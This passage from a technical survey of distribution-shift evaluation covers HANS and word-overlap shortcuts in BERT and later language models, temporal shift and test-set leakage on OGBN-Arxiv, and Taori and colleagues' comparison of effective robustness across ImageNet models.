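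The variation also affects comparisons between training methods. With a standard deviation of 12 points, the difference between two single runs of the same method has a standard deviation of 12 × √2, or about 17 points. A new method could appear to gain 17 points on non-entailed overlap pairs without being any better. Averaging five runs of each method reduces the standard error of the difference to 12 × √(2/5), or about 8 points. McCoy, Min and Linzen suspect that the true variation is larger, because they didn't repeat BERT's pretraining.

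MNLI accuracy is a poor guide for choosing between these runs, so HANS is an attractive test for methods that rank models without using labels from the shifted data, such as the geometric score TopoGeoScore.

### Two groups of runs

Part of the variation has a pattern. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took the weights θ of two runs, A and B, and mixed them in different proportions:

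θ(α) = αθ(A) + (1 − α)θ(B), with α between 0 and 1

They then measured each mixture's loss on MNLI. If two runs have losses of 0.50 and 0.54, a half-and-half mixture would have a loss of about 0.52 if the loss changed evenly along the way. If its loss is 0.70 instead, the barrier between the runs is 0.18. Juneja and colleagues used the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between two runs as the distance between them, and sorted the 100 runs into groups.

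Twelve runs formed a separate group, averaging 83.9% on MNLI and 9.6% on non-entailed overlap pairs, compared with 84.4% and 30.1% for the other 88. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the 12 treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words, while the larger group is somewhat sensitive to grammatical structure.

Grammatical knowledge can also lower a HANS score. A model must recognise clauses to use the constituent shortcut. Runs that did well on non-entailed constituent pairs tended to belong to the group of 12 and to do worse on MNLI. Juneja and colleagues suspect that these runs hadn't learned enough grammar to use the shortcut. A higher score on that part of HANS therefore doesn't always indicate a better model.

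*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, a later study of the same 100 runs (2023), says that grouping the runs by barriers is essentially equivalent to grouping them by overlap accuracy. That claim is too strong, because accuracy within the larger group still had a standard deviation of 11 points. The pattern may also be specific to certain models. RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but more pretraining, did better on the overlap pairs and showed no clear groups.

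### Adding a few counterexamples

Min and colleagues considered two explanations for BERT's failures. BERT might lack the necessary grammatical knowledge, or it might have the knowledge but never learn from MNLI that the task requires it. If the second is right, training on a few examples of one construction should improve results on others too.

They made new training pairs by swapping the subject and object of MNLI sentences. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", for example, became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", with the label "neutral". The results below are averages over 15 runs for each number of added pairs, and over the earlier 100 runs for ordinary training:

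| Test pairs | No added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84% | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| Overlap, non-entailment | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| Overlap, entailment | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |
| Subsequence, non-entailment | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
| Subsequence, entailment | 99% | 99% | 84% | 85% |
| Constituent, non-entailment | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |
| Constituent, entailment | 99% | 98% | 97% | 97% |

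BERT scored 100% on swapped subjects and objects after 405 pairs, about 0.1% of the size of MNLI, were added to its training data. With 1,215 added pairs, its accuracy on non-entailed relative clauses rose from 33% to 83%, even though all the added pairs were made by swapping subjects and objects. Adding pairs with randomly shuffled words didn't help. These results support the idea that BERT already had much of the grammatical knowledge. The exception was non-entailed passives, on which BERT's accuracy was 29% with 405 added pairs and 13% with 1,215.

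The gain from 28% to 73% overstates the improvement, because the models also answered "non-entailment" more often when it was wrong. Averaged over both labels, accuracy rose from 62% to 75% on overlap pairs. On subsequence pairs it rose only from 52% to 54%, so nearly all of the apparent gain there came from answering "non-entailment" more often.

### Larger models and longer training

Bigger models with more pretraining do better on HANS without any added pairs. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained each of these models on MNLI five times:

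| Model | MNLI | HANS overall |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% |

These are overall scores, so they can again hide low accuracy on the non-entailment pairs. If RoBERTa-large got 99% of the entailment pairs right, it got only about 55% of the others right.

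Tu and colleagues trained for up to 20 passes through the data instead of the usual three or four. BERT-base's MNLI accuracy levelled off after about three passes, but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. Stopping when source accuracy levels off therefore loses some accuracy on the shifted data. Tu and colleagues compare their 62.5% on HANS with an earlier score of 53.8% from a single run. The 100 runs with three passes averaged 57%, so the benefit of longer training is probably closer to five points than nine.

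Their main experiment looked for the source of the improvement. They counted 727 non-entailment pairs in MNLI where every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, perhaps because the two groups matched words differently. They then removed non-entailment pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the most overlap. After they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause this drop.

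Pretraining therefore seems to help models learn from rare counterexamples rather than handle patterns they have never seen. This also explains why longer training helps, since models took more than 15 passes over the training data to fit the rare pairs fully but far fewer to fit the rest.

### Debiasing against a known shortcut

Other methods train a model to ignore a shortcut the researcher has already identified. One of them, product of experts, first trains a weak model that can use only the shortcut. During the main model's training, it multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1.

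Suppose the weak model gives "entailment" a probability of 90% and "non-entailment" 10%, while the main model gives each 50%. The combined prediction is then 90% to 10%. If the answer is "entailment", the loss is small and the main model learns little from the pair. If the answer is "non-entailment", the loss is large, and training pushes the main model to use evidence that the shortcut misses. Researchers discard the weak model after training.

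Min and colleagues collected published HANS results for several methods. All of those below use BERT:

| Method | Overall | Entailment: overlap | Subsequence | Constituent | Non-entailment: overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57% | 96% | 99% | 99% | 28% | 5% | 13% |
| 405 swapped pairs | 63% | 77% | 84% | 97% | 71% | 25% | 23% |
| Product of experts | 67% | 94% | 96% | 98% | 62% | 19% | 30% |
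| DRiFt-HAND | 66% | 77% | 71% | 76% | 71% | 41% | 61% |
| Learned-Mixin+H | 69% | 68% | 84% | 81% | 77% | 45% | 60% |
| Extra weight on difficult pairs | 74% | 77% | 91% | 93% | 82% | 41% | 61% |

Product of experts and DRiFt-HAND have almost the same overall score but make different mistakes. Product of experts averages 96% on entailment pairs and 37% on non-entailment pairs, while DRiFt-HAND averages 75% and 58%. Which one is better depends on which kind of error does more harm.

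Debiasing against word overlap and then testing on HANS is a bit like training on noise and then testing on ImageNet-C's noise group. A good score shows that the method can remove a shortcut someone has identified, but not that it would help with one nobody has noticed. The best overall score in the table comes from a method that gives more weight to training pairs that are difficult for models, without requiring anyone to identify the shortcut.

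*UNMASK* (2026) presents a method that searches for shortcuts automatically and then applies product of experts. With this method, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs averaged 54.3% over three runs, compared with 9.5% for ordinary training. Simpler search methods reached about 40%. The gain over ordinary training is large, but the lead over the simpler methods is uncertain because the 54.3% has a standard deviation of 18.9 points and the simpler methods were each run only once.

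### What artificial sentences can establish

HANS covers few constructions, in sentences that people rarely write. Only 15 templates contradict the shortcuts, and each counts equally, however rare its construction is in ordinary text. The template for "The senators paid in the office danced" counts as much as one that simply swaps subject and object. A HANS score therefore doesn't estimate accuracy on any real collection of sentences.

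Tu and colleagues provide evidence that the test is also narrow. They compared HANS with PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words but often differ in meaning. When they trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each set, all the models quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS. HANS sentences are also shorter, averaging 9.2 words compared with 20.7 in PAWS. The larger pretrained models' gains on HANS did not carry over to PAWS. On the PAWS pairs built from Quora questions, RoBERTa-large scored 39.5% after training on ordinary question pairs, while a BERT without pretraining scored 40.6%.

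McCoy and colleagues found a similar limit when they tested BERT on another group's comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. Adding HANS-like pairs to the training data raised accuracy on non-entailed examples from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

The argument for HANS is that it isolates a cause of failure. In an ordinary set of difficult sentences, a model might fail because of rare words, missing world knowledge or wrong labels. HANS uses simple words, and McCoy and colleagues predicted in advance which half of the pairs a model would get wrong if it relied on the shortcuts. All four models they tested failed on that half and did well on the other.

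HANS alone can't fully establish that models rely on word overlap. Every pair has complete word overlap, so a model that answered "entailment" to any short, odd sentence would produce the same pattern. Changing the training data and then testing on HANS gives stronger evidence. Removing high-overlap counterexamples from MNLI lowered HANS scores, and adding swapped MNLI sentences raised them. Some real sentences also support this explanation. The MNLI pairs that all 100 BERT runs got wrong include one where the second sentence only exchanges the names "Whitebelly" and "Gray Cloud".

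HANS is better suited to testing whether a model uses word overlap than to ranking models by general robustness. A low score on non-entailment pairs is a clear warning that the model may rely on overlap, but a high score is harder to interpret because training on a few hundred well-chosen pairs can produce much of it.

### HANS and current language models

Researchers have continued to use HANS as models have grown. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) includes an analysis of HANS in its appendix, for a language model with 530 billion parameters. BERT-base has 110 million. By 2022, researchers could test a model by describing the task in a prompt, without first training it on MNLI.

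Later models trained on MNLI can still fail on HANS as earlier ones did. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), the baseline models answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS pairs. On a balanced test, this limits overall accuracy to 55.3%, even if every "non-entailment" answer is right. Adding a diagram of each sentence's meaning made the models answer "non-entailment" more often but didn't improve generalisation to HANS.

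*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) trained LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MNLI. Using a written statement of the task as an extra training signal raised accuracy on non-entailment pairs from 39.2% to 47.5% for LLaMA and from 45.1% to 50.3% for Qwen, though accuracy varied with the statement's wording. Both models still got about half of these pairs wrong, but they had little task training, so this is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

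Prompt wording matters especially on HANS. If one prompt makes a model answer "entailment" more readily than another, accuracy can rise on entailment examples and fall on non-entailment examples while the overall score barely changes. Researchers who test models by prompting should therefore try several wordings and report accuracy on both labels for each.

Word overlap may also affect current models on other tests. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models tended to do worse on inference pairs with longer sentences and less word overlap, and suggested that high overlap may explain their strong results on metaphors. This is a correlation, and pairs with less overlap may be harder for other reasons.

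Recent models may score highly on HANS partly because their web training data included it or similar pairs. HANS and its answers have been public since 2019, and the Megatron-Turing appendix describes a further 30,000 training pairs made in the same way. BERT's perfect score after training on similar pairs shows how much such exposure could help. Researchers could test whether a model had memorised particular sentences by filling the old templates with new nouns and verbs. Testing whether it had learned the templates themselves would require new constructions with the same complete word overlap.

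## Training on older papers and testing on newer ones: OGBN-Arxiv

OGBN-Arxiv splits computer science papers by date, so the test measures the effect of whatever changed in the field over the years rather than of a shift someone designed. Its examples are also linked to each other, unlike those in the other four test sets.

Each of the graph's 169,343 papers, all from the preprint site arXiv, comes with 128 numbers, made by converting every word of its title and abstract into 128 numbers and averaging them. The 40 subject areas include machine learning and operating systems. Park, Park and Park (2026), in *STAMP*, give the sizes of the official split:

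| Part | Publication year | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Up to 2017 | 90,941 | 53.7% |
| Validation | 2018 | 29,799 | 17.6% |
| Test | 2019 or later | 48,603 | 28.7% |

### How a network uses citations

A graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the simplest GNNs, classifies papers as follows:

1. Start with the 128 numbers of every paper.
2. Replace each paper's numbers with a weighted sum of its own and those of the papers linked to it.
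3. Multiply the result by a matrix of learned weights and set negative values to zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 in each further layer.
5. In the last layer, compute 40 scores for each paper and choose the subject with the highest.

Steps 2 and 3 have this formula:

new h(v) = max(0, W · Σ h(u) / √(d(u) · d(v)))

Here h(u) is the list of numbers for paper u, W is the weight matrix, and d(u) is the number of links u has. The sum covers paper v and its neighbours, and each paper counts as linked to itself. If a paper has a value of 0.2 on some feature, its three neighbours have 0.8, and all four papers have four links including the one to themselves, then each value is multiplied by 1/√(4 × 4), or a quarter. The paper's new value is (0.2 + 3 × 0.8) / 4 = 0.65 before step 3. A robotics paper with an unusual abstract can therefore still end up with values typical of robotics papers if its neighbours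 have them.

Most implementations let information flow both ways along a citation, so a paper from 2012 receives information from a 2019 paper that cites it. *Shift-Robust Node Classification via Graph Adversarial Clustering* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), for example, lists 2,501,829 links, which is two for each of the 1,166,243 citations plus one from each paper to itself.

Using the citation links improves test accuracy a great deal. The Open Graph Benchmark paper reported 71.7% for a GCN, which uses the links, and 55.5% for an ordinary neural network that used only the 128 numbers describing each paper.

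Citation links also break an assumption behind most discussions of distribution shift, that each example is drawn independently from P or Q. A CIFAR-10 model labels each photograph without using the others in the test set, but adding or removing a paper two links away can change a GCN's prediction for a given paper. Linked papers also tend to share a subject, so one misleading group of neighbours can cause many related errors. A description of the shift therefore has to cover the links as well as the papers.

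### Whether the network sees the future

In the official test, the whole graph is normally available during training. The network can use the text features and citations of the validation and test papers, but never receives their labels. Researchers call this the transductive setting. A GCN learning to classify a 2017 paper may therefore use the features of a 2019 test paper that cites it.

The alternative is to hide future papers completely during training. A researcher trains the network on the graph as it stood at the end of 2017, then adds the later papers and classifies them with the weights fixed. Zhu and colleagues describe this kind of setting as close to real applications, where a model trained on an earlier snapshot has to work on a growing graph, but their own method also trains on the later graph without its labels.

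The difference resembles the one between adapted and unadapted scores on ImageNet-C. Transductive accuracy is the relevant figure for someone sorting a large batch of unlabeled papers they already have, but it is less relevant to a site that has to classify future submissions.

Even hiding future papers during training doesn't fully recreate that second case. A 2019 paper in the finished graph may have links from 2020 papers that cite it, but on the day it appeared, its only links were to the papers it cited. To test classification on that day, a researcher would have to remove all later citations before each prediction.

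### Different splits under the same name

Several studies split OGBN-Arxiv in their own way. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation*, train on papers from before 2011 and test on three later periods, as do Zhu and colleagues. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, leave a gap of six years between training and testing.

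| Split | Training papers | Test papers |
|---|---|---|
| Official | Up to 2017 (90,941) | 2019 or later (48,603) |
| Three test periods | Before 2011 (12,974) | 2014–2016 (28,374), 2016–2018 (51,241) and 2018–2020 (48,603) |
| Six-year gap | Up to 2010 | 2017 or later |

The sizes in the middle row come from Zhu and colleagues, who also have 28,151 validation papers from 2011 to 2014. Their last test period contains exactly as many papers as the official test set, and is almost certainly the same set of papers. This makes it possible to see how much accuracy depends on the rest of the experiment:

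| Experiment | Labeled training papers | GCN accuracy on the newest papers |
|---|---|---|
| Open Graph Benchmark | Up to 2017 | 71.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Before 2011 | 53.8% |
| Jin and colleagues | Before 2011 | 35.8% |

The 18-point difference between the first two results doesn't isolate the effect of the training papers' age, because the official split provides seven times as many labeled papers as well as more recent ones. One way to separate the two effects would be to train on 12,974 random papers from the official training set and compare the result with training on the 12,974 oldest.

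The last two results differ by another 18 points, although both experiments use the same years. Jin and colleagues used a GCN with five layers of 32 units each, while Zhu and colleagues used 256 units. This may explain much of the difference, but the experiments also differ in other ways.

Accuracies from these experiments therefore can't be ranked together. On the newest papers, Zhu and colleagues' method scores 59.1% and Jin and colleagues' method scores 38.8% with a GCN. Most of that 20-point gap comes from their baselines, because the methods improve on those baselines by 5.3 and 3.0 points. The dataset's name doesn't identify the split either, since Jin and colleagues use the three test periods in one experiment and the official proportions in others, where they damage the features or links of the test graph. Reports of how well a score ranks checkpoints on OGBN-Arxiv therefore need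 to state the split.

### What changes over the years

At least three things change in the graph: the mix of subjects, the vocabulary and the pattern of citations.

The mix of subjects is the easiest to check. Zhu and colleagues plotted the frequencies of the 40 subjects and found that they changed dramatically between the training, validation and test periods. A model trained on the old frequencies will tend to underestimate the probability of subjects that have since grown, as the pneumonia model did with pneumonia when the disease became more common.

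A word's meaning can change in ways the features don't capture. In an older paper, "transformer" is likely to mean an electrical device, while in a paper from 2019 it may mean a type of neural network. The official features represent each word with the same numbers wherever it appears, so a classifier can only distinguish the two meanings using the other words and the citations.

Part of the change in citation patterns comes from the dataset's end date and would occur even if researchers' citing habits stayed the same. A 2012 paper has links to the papers it cites and to several years of papers that cite it. The newest papers have almost no later papers to cite them, so nearly all their neighbours are older or about the same age.

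Jin and colleagues measured the overall shift by comparing a trained GCN's internal features Z for training papers and for later ones. They used the central moment discrepancy, which adds up the differences between the averages, the variances and the higher moments of the two sets. Leaving out its scaling constants, it is:

distance = ‖mean(Z₁) − mean(Z₂)‖ + Σ ‖cₖ(Z₁) − cₖ(Z₂)‖, for k = 2, 3, ...

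Here cₖ is the k-th central moment, so c₂ is the variance. The results were:

| Period | Distance from training papers | GCN accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2011–2014 (validation) | 2.5 | 45.3% |
| 2014–2016 | 14.7 | 41.3% |
| 2016–2018 | 20.6 | 38.7% |
| 2018–2020 | 10.4 | 35.8% |

Accuracy falls steadily with time, but the distance doesn't rise steadily. Jin and colleagues point out that the three test periods have larger distances and lower accuracies than the validation period. Among the test periods, however, the one with the smallest distance has the lowest accuracy. The measure uses no labels, so it can't detect a change in which subject goes with which features. It also gives differences that don't affect the classification as much weight as those that do.

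Park and colleagues asked how much of the variation between papers depends on their year. If m is the average of all papers' features, m(t) the average for year t, and n(t) the number of papers from that year, the share explained by time is:

R² = Σ n(t) · ‖m(t) − m‖² / Σ ‖x − m‖²

The first sum is over years, and the second is over every paper's features x. Year explained only 2.7% of the variance, or 3.4% when papers were weighted by their number of links. Adding the subject explained another 42%. Park and colleagues computed these figures on RoBERTa features, not the official 128-dimensional ones.

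So papers from different years are much more alike on average than papers on different subjects, but this doesn't show that time has little effect on accuracy. If each paper had 100 equally variable features, and the year completely determined two of them and didn't affect the rest, time would explain only 2% of the variance. A classifier that relied on those two features could still fail badly on new papers. R² also compares only averages, so it wouldn't detect that a subject's papers had become more varied.

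### Separating kinds of shift with GOOD

The official split mixes all these changes and has no test papers from the training years, so it can't show how much accuracy a network loses to the shift. GOOD (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for distribution shift on graphs, addresses both problems with new splits of OGBN-Arxiv and other datasets.

GOOD creates covariate shift by grouping papers by year or number of links and putting different groups in the training and test sets. It creates concept shift by keeping the same groups in both sets but changing how they relate to the papers' subjects. For example, most vision papers in the training set might be recent and most theory papers old, while the test set has the opposite pattern. A network that uses modern vocabulary to identify vision papers would make errors, even though its training set included papers of every age and subject.

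GOOD also holds out test papers that follow the training distribution, so researchers can calculate an accuracy gap for a single trained network. It includes a random split with no shift for further comparison. But the labels "covariate" and "concept" describe how GOOD selects the papers, and don't guarantee that a split contains only that kind of shift. If authors began to file similar papers under a different subject, a split by year would include that change too.

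Guo and colleagues follow GOOD in testing each kind of shift separately. They compared 12 methods on the split with a six-year gap. OFA, a model designed to handle many different graph tasks, had the smallest drop in accuracy, 9.61 points. When they instead trained on papers with many links and tested on papers with few, across six datasets, GraphMAE had the smallest average drop, 6.75 points. A method that handles newer papers well may therefore handle papers with few links less well.

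### What methods designed for the shift achieve

One common approach is to make old and new papers look alike to the classifier. It often fails on this graph. Zhu and colleagues compared several such methods with an ordinary GCN:

| Method | 2014–2016 | 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 56.2% | 53.8% |
| DANN | 54.3% | 46.2% |
| CMD | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| SR-GNN | 54.4% | 55.0% |
| Training on the classifier's own guesses | 57.3% | 55.6% |
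| SRNC | 58.1% | 59.1% |

DANN trains a second network to distinguish old papers from new ones and penalises the classifier when that network succeeds. CMD uses the central moment discrepancy as a penalty, and SR-GNN uses the same penalty but also gives the training papers different weights. Only SR-GNN beat the ordinary GCN in either period shown, and only by 1.2 points. DANN also failed to beat an ordinary GCN in Jin and colleagues' experiment, where it averaged 36.6% over the three periods and the GCN averaged 38.6%.

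Zhu and colleagues blame a change in the relation between features and subjects, though they concede this is hard to demonstrate directly. The change in how common each subject is could also explain the failure. If machine learning papers grow from 10% to 30% of the total, old and new papers should not look the same overall. Forcing them to match can make some new machine learning papers resemble papers on other subjects.

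SRNC, Zhu and colleagues' own method, looks for clusters in the later graph instead. A second network divides the papers into 40 clusters with many links inside each, then uses the labeled older papers to match clusters to subjects. The classifier trains on the correct labels for older papers and the cluster-based labels for newer ones. SRNC gained 5.3 points over the ordinary GCN in the last period. Training on the classifier's own guesses gained 1.8 points, so most of the improvement came from the clusters. Both methods use the unlabeled test graph in training, so their gains partly reflect extra information.

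Jin and colleagues' method, GTrans, keeps the trained network fixed and edits the test graph. It adjusts the papers' features and removes some links over five or ten steps. Without labels, it needs a substitute for the classification loss, so it favours changes that keep a paper's internal features similar when half of the links are missing and different from those computed with shuffled inputs. The table shows average accuracy over the three test periods for four types of GNN:

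| Network | Ordinary training | DropEdge | Tent | GTrans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 38.6% | 41.3% | 39.3% | 41.6% |
| GraphSAGE | 39.6% | 38.9% | 39.6% | 40.4% |
| GAT | 40.6% | 42.5% | 40.1% | 43.8% |
| GPR | 44.4% | 43.7% | – | 46.0% |

DropEdge removes random links during training, and Tent uses the test data to adjust the batch normalisation layers, which GPR doesn't have. GTrans improved every network by 0.8 to 3.2 points. But GPR with ordinary training did better than any of the other three networks with GTrans, so the choice of network mattered more than the method for handling the shift. For the GCN, DropEdge achieved nearly the same gain as GTrans without using the test graph.

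STAMP is a smaller change to the way a network averages neighbours. It first averages the neighbours from each year, then averages the years:

message to v = (1 / number of years) · Σ (average features of v's neighbours from year t)

If a paper has eight neighbours from 2018 and two from 2010, an ordinary average gives 2018 a weight of 80%, while STAMP gives each year 50%. STAMP therefore reduces the effect of a change in the ages of a paper's neighbours. Park and colleagues leave out years with no neighbours.

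On an artificial graph where most links between papers from the same year connected different classes, STAMP raised a GCN's accuracy from 19.5% to 84.7%. On the official OGBN-Arxiv split, where the shift wasn't designed to suit the method, it raised the accuracy of a much stronger system from 77.95% to 78.20%. That gain was small but statistically significant over ten runs. STAMP's theory assumes that a neighbour's average features depend only on its year, but Park and colleagues conclude from their variance measurements that OGBN-Arxiv doesn't support that strict assumption.

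The 78.20% is the highest accuracy in Park and colleagues' comparison, 6.5 points above the original GCN. Nearly all of that improvement came from the system to which they added STAMP, which combined text features from language models with more elaborate training. Better features have therefore raised accuracy on the official split far more than this correction for time. Ordinary networks also have room to improve. Park and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which well-tuned classic GNNs matched or beat newer designs on several datasets, including this one.

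### Text encoders that may know the test papers

Another problem arises when a language model converts each paper's title and abstract into numbers, because most of these models are trained on huge collections of text. If that text includes papers from 2019 or later, the numbers may already reflect the vocabulary of the test period. The classifier's labels still stop at 2017, but the split no longer tests a system trained only on past data.

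A more serious possibility is that the model was trained on the test labels. Each paper's arXiv page shows its abstract next to its subject areas, so a large language model trained on that page could have memorised the label. The system that Park and colleagues improved uses TAPE, in which GPT-3.5 suggests subjects for each paper and explains its choice, and a smaller model turns that text into features. GPT-3.5 came out well after the test papers, so its training data could have included their arXiv pages.

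Older features don't fully avoid the first problem. The 128 official features for each paper come from word representations learned on a large academic corpus, which probably included later papers. Guo and colleagues train their classifier on papers up to 2010 but encode the text with Sentence-BERT, which dates from 2019. Their 9.61-point drop is therefore for a classifier that combines old labels with a newer encoder.

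Researchers have tried to check for exposure by testing on papers too new for the language model to have read. He, Bresson and colleagues (2023), who introduced TAPE in *Harnessing Explanations*, built a dataset of papers from 2023 and found that TAPE still helped. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a similar dataset for *Can LLMs Effectively Leverage Graph Structural Information through Prompts, and Why?* They found no substantial evidence that leaked test data explained the performance of the language models they studied.

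These results make memorised labels a less likely explanation for those models' scores. But the new dataset's papers also have different subjects and fewer citations, so a lower score on it wouldn't prove that a model had memorised the old papers, and a similar score wouldn't rule it out. A fairer check is to compare a language model's lead over a simple baseline on both datasets. If the lead is 6 points on the old papers and 5 on the new ones, exposure to the old papers probably explains little of it, but if it falls from 6 points to 1, exposure becomes a serious possibility.

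The check also goes out of date quickly. Papers from 2023 were new to GPT-3.5, but a 2026 language model's training data may well include them and their subject labels.

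## Comparing hundreds of models on synthetic and natural shifts

A better ImageNet-C score matters most if the network also does better on unaltered photographs. Testing one or two networks can't show whether it does, because networks with higher source accuracy usually do better on other tests too. Taori and colleagues therefore tested 204 existing ImageNet models under 213 conditions, most of them corruptions at different severities, and looked for gains that source accuracy didn't explain.

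### The models and the shifts

The 78 "standard" models used only the usual ImageNet training set and no special method for robustness. They range from AlexNet to EfficientNet, a family of networks from 2019. Another 86 models had a robustness intervention, such as adversarial training, AugMix or a change to the network's layers. A further 30 trained on much more data, in some cases a billion Instagram photographs. (These published counts add up to 194, not 204.)

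The natural shifts are of three kinds:

| Kind of shift | Test sets | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, and single frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust | Recognising familiar classes in newly collected images |
| Consistency | The same two video collections | Being right on a frame and on up to 20 similar frames around it |
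| Adversarially filtered | ImageNet-A | Recognising images that a ResNet-50 got wrong |

Some of these sets cover only part of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. ObjectNet, for example, shares 113. For these sets, Taori and colleagues measured source accuracy on the shared classes only. The synthetic shifts were 38 corruption types, images redrawn in artistic styles, and adversarial examples.

ImageNet-A behaves unlike the other natural sets because its makers used a model to filter the images. Models less accurate on ImageNet than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least eight on ImageNet-A. A low ImageNet-A score may therefore only mean that a model resembles the one used to filter the images.

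### Effective and relative robustness

To separate robustness from source accuracy, Taori and colleagues fitted a baseline curve β for each shift, using only the standard models. It gives the expected shifted accuracy for a source accuracy x:

logit β(x) = a · logit(x) + b, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The fit determines a and b. The two scores are then:

effective robustness: ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(source accuracy of f)

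relative robustness: τ(f′) = shifted accuracy of f′ − shifted accuracy of f

Here f is the original model and f′ is the same model with a robustness intervention, so relative robustness is how much the intervention changes accuracy on the shifted test set.

Suppose that a is 1 and b is −ln 2. The curve then halves a model's odds of being right. A source accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, which become 2 to 1, or 66.7%. The table starts with an ordinary model on this curve and adds two altered versions:

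| Model | Source accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Baseline | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0 | – |
| With special training | 75% | 64% | 60% | +4 points | −2.7 points |
| Guessing on half the images | 40% | 33.3% | 25% | +8.3 points | −33.3 points |

The specially trained model beats the curve, but the original is still more accurate on the shifted data. The last row is based on what Miller and colleagues observed, that mixing a good model's answers with random guesses can lift it above the trend. With 1,000 classes, guesses are almost never right, so both accuracies halve while the baseline falls further. An intervention is therefore useful only if both scores are positive, and Taori and colleagues found few models that achieved this.

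### Little transfer from corruptions to new photographs

Source accuracy predicted the standard models' accuracy on new photographs very well. The fits had an r² of 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on both ObjectNet and single frames from ImageNet-Vid-Robust, and 0.83 on single frames from YTBB-Robust, whose categories match ImageNet's less well. Most robustness interventions left models close to the curve fitted to the standard models.

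The results for individual models show that a corruption score can be a poor predictor of performance on ImageNetV2. The corruption column averages all 38 types, including two versions of most ImageNet-C corruptions, so it isn't comparable with the ImageNet-C averages in earlier sections.

| Model and training | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy under corruption | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
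| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.77 |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.53 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.08 |
| ResNet-50, four ImageNet-C corruptions | 72.7% | 51.8% | +0.05 |
| ResNet-152, 11,000 ImageNet classes | 76.2% | 47.3% | +2.09 |
| EfficientNet-B8, AdvProp | 85.4% | 71.9% | +0.51 |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram photographs | 85.4% | 65.5% | +1.26 |

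DeepAugment and AugMix together add almost 17 points under corruption but only 0.7 points of effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The last two models have nearly the same source accuracy, and the one that handles corruption better has less effective robustness. (AdvProp is a form of adversarial training that also improves ordinary accuracy.)

Among all non-standard models, robustness to corruptions had a Pearson correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and about zero with effective robustness on ObjectNet. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Robustness to adversarial attacks had a correlation of −0.05 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2.

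"Little to no transfer" describes those two test sets better than the video frames, where the correlations with corruption robustness were 0.61 and 0.52. On single frames from YTBB-Robust, training a ResNet-50 on JPEG compression gave it an effective robustness of 5.4 points and a relative robustness of 6.3, and training on Gaussian noise gave 3.6 and 4.0. These are clear gains on unaltered images, but the same methods brought no consistent benefit on the other natural sets.

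Results also differed between individual corruptions. Robustness to the published brightness images correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 at 0.56, but the correlation was 0.34 when the brightness changes were applied in memory. The hidden compression in ImageNet-C's files may contribute to this difference. A correlation also doesn't mean that training on a corruption will help. A ResNet-50 trained on brightness changes had an effective robustness of −0.28 on ImageNetV2.

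Failing to adjust for source accuracy can make transfer look much stronger. Taori and colleagues discuss an earlier study that reported correlations near 0.95 between accuracy on colour corruptions and robustness on video. When they adjusted for source accuracy and used more carefully checked videos, they found correlations between 0.1 and 0.5. One of their models, trained on changes in colour saturation, lost only 1% of accuracy under such changes, compared with 12% for an ordinary model. On the video test it lost 18%, almost as much as the ordinary model's 19%.

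Adversarial training shows why relative robustness matters. On the ImageNet-Vid-Robust consistency test, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 averaged 4.3 points above the baseline curve, but their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points because they had lost so much source accuracy.

### What larger training sets changed

Training on more data was the only intervention that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, but not every large dataset had this effect. A ResNet-101 trained on 300 million Google images, about 300 times as much data as a standard model, had an effective robustness of −0.23 points on ImageNetV2. EfficientNet-L2, trained partly on the same dataset, had +1.1 points.

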